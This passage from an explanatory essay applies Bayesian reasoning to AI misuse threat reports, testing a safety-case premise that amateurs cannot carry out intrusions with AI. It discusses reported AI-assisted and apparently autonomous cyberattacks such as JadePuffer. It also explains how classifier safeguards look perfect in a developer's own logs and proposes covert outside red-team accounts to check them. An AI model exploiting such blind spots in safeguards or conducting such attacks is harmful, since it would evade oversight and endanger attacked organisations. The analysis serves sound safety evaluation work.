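The factor of six depends on how reports are selected. Suppose a report of an amateur's successful break-in has a 30 per cent chance of appearing if the premise is false. If the premise is true, there is still a 5 per cent chance that such a report appears because investigators mistook a skilled attacker for an amateur. The report is then six times as likely when the premise is false. But if the company likes dramatic conclusions and the 5 per cent chance is really 15 per cent, the report is only twice as likely. The probability that the premise is true then falls from 80 per cent to 67 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

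The September cases should shift the odds on premise A by a factor of two at most. Skilled people would use AI to work faster whether or not amateurs could break in, so Anthropic would probably have had similar cases to report if A were true. It also had good reason to publish a clear case of a beginner, because that would have best illustrated its headline. The lack of such a case favours A, but only slightly, because a developer can rarely establish how much a user knows.

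JadePuffer provides separate evidence, because Sysdig worked from an attacked server and not from a developer's logs. If it also warrants a factor of two, an assessor who began at 80 per cent would now be at 50 per cent. Both factors are rough judgements, and someone who thought the operator was probably an expert would choose a smaller one for JadePuffer. But if the probability is near 50 per cent, a safety argument shouldn't rely on A. Even 80 per cent leaves a one in five chance that the premise is wrong, which is a lot if the argument includes no other safeguard against serious harm.

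The developer could then assume that amateurs can complete intrusions and show that its safeguards still keep the risk acceptable. If it has the evidence, it could also keep a narrower premise, for example that amateurs cannot break into well-defended industrial networks.

Court records could reverse part of the change. If police identified the hacktivist and the records showed that this person had worked in security for ten years, the case would no longer count against A. An experiment could have a larger effect. A would become more plausible if volunteers with no security experience repeatedly failed to break into a realistic practice network, even with the best available model and its safeguards off. The developer would have to repeat the experiment for each stronger model. The conviction of someone who had clearly been a beginner would settle the question against A.

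### Common errors

Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse", but other people who use the evidence tend to leave such warnings out, which makes it easy to treat a striking case as typical. Jackson and colleagues compare the 2025 extortion case with GTG-1002 and conclude that within a year the threat had evolved from AI that assists individuals to autonomous agents. Because one company chose these two cases for their novelty, they show that both kinds of attack happened but can't show that one kind was replacing the other.

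A lack of reports can also be mistaken for proof of safety. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack. Their key points make the stronger claim that AI systems "cannot yet" carry out attacks autonomously. They had other grounds, including laboratory tests in which models lost track of long tasks, but the lack of reports added little support for the claim. Five months later, Sysdig reported JadePuffer as a fully autonomous attack. Some security companies doubt that it was, but the statement that nobody has reported such an attack is now out of date.

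Counting one source twice is harder to avoid, because citations often don't show where the evidence originated. CyberScoop reported in September that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The article attributes this claim to Anthropic's report, so it adds no new evidence against A.

Google's records influenced the attack types that Rodriguez and colleagues chose, and Murray and colleagues started from those types, so if both studies emphasise phishing, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Malcolm Murray, who led the second study, was also a chapter lead for the *International AI Safety Report*. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it is another reason not to treat the three works as independent.

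The most serious error is to test a developer's safeguards only against its own data. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful requests. A classifier recognises and blocks 900 but misses the other 100, which succeed. The developer's records show 900 harmful requests and no successes, so the safeguards seem perfect even though they stopped only 90 per cent of the harmful requests.

The people who investigate misuse may also help build the defences. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, for example, works with the company's safeguards staff on improvements. This is a sensible way to fix problems quickly, but it is not an independent check on whether the safeguards work. To get an independent check, a developer could have outside testers misuse its model from accounts its investigators don't know about, and publish how many of those accounts it caught. Evidence from victims, decoys and other companies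 could reveal misuse the testers did not think of.

### Acting on early evidence

Threat reports are often the earliest evidence available, which is a reason to use them despite their many sources of error. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covers incidents up to October 2025, while Anthropic's September 2026 report includes cases from August 2026. A developer can sometimes see an operation before there are any victims. Anthropic found several propaganda campaigns while the people behind them were still planning and writing the material.

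Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A developer with a doubtful premise faces the same dilemma.

How sure the developer needs to be that a premise is false depends on what the precaution costs. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm if the premise were false, it is worth taking once the chance that the premise is false exceeds 10 per cent. A developer who is 80 per cent confident in the premise should take that precaution before any threat report appears. If the precaution costs $7 million, the chance has to exceed 70 per cent. One report that lowers confidence to 40 per cent would not justify the precaution, but a second independent report would.

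For premise A, a developer could start the experiment with volunteers immediately, since that is a smaller commitment than withdrawing a model. While waiting for the results, the developer could also add the scenarios with amateur attackers to its risk estimates.
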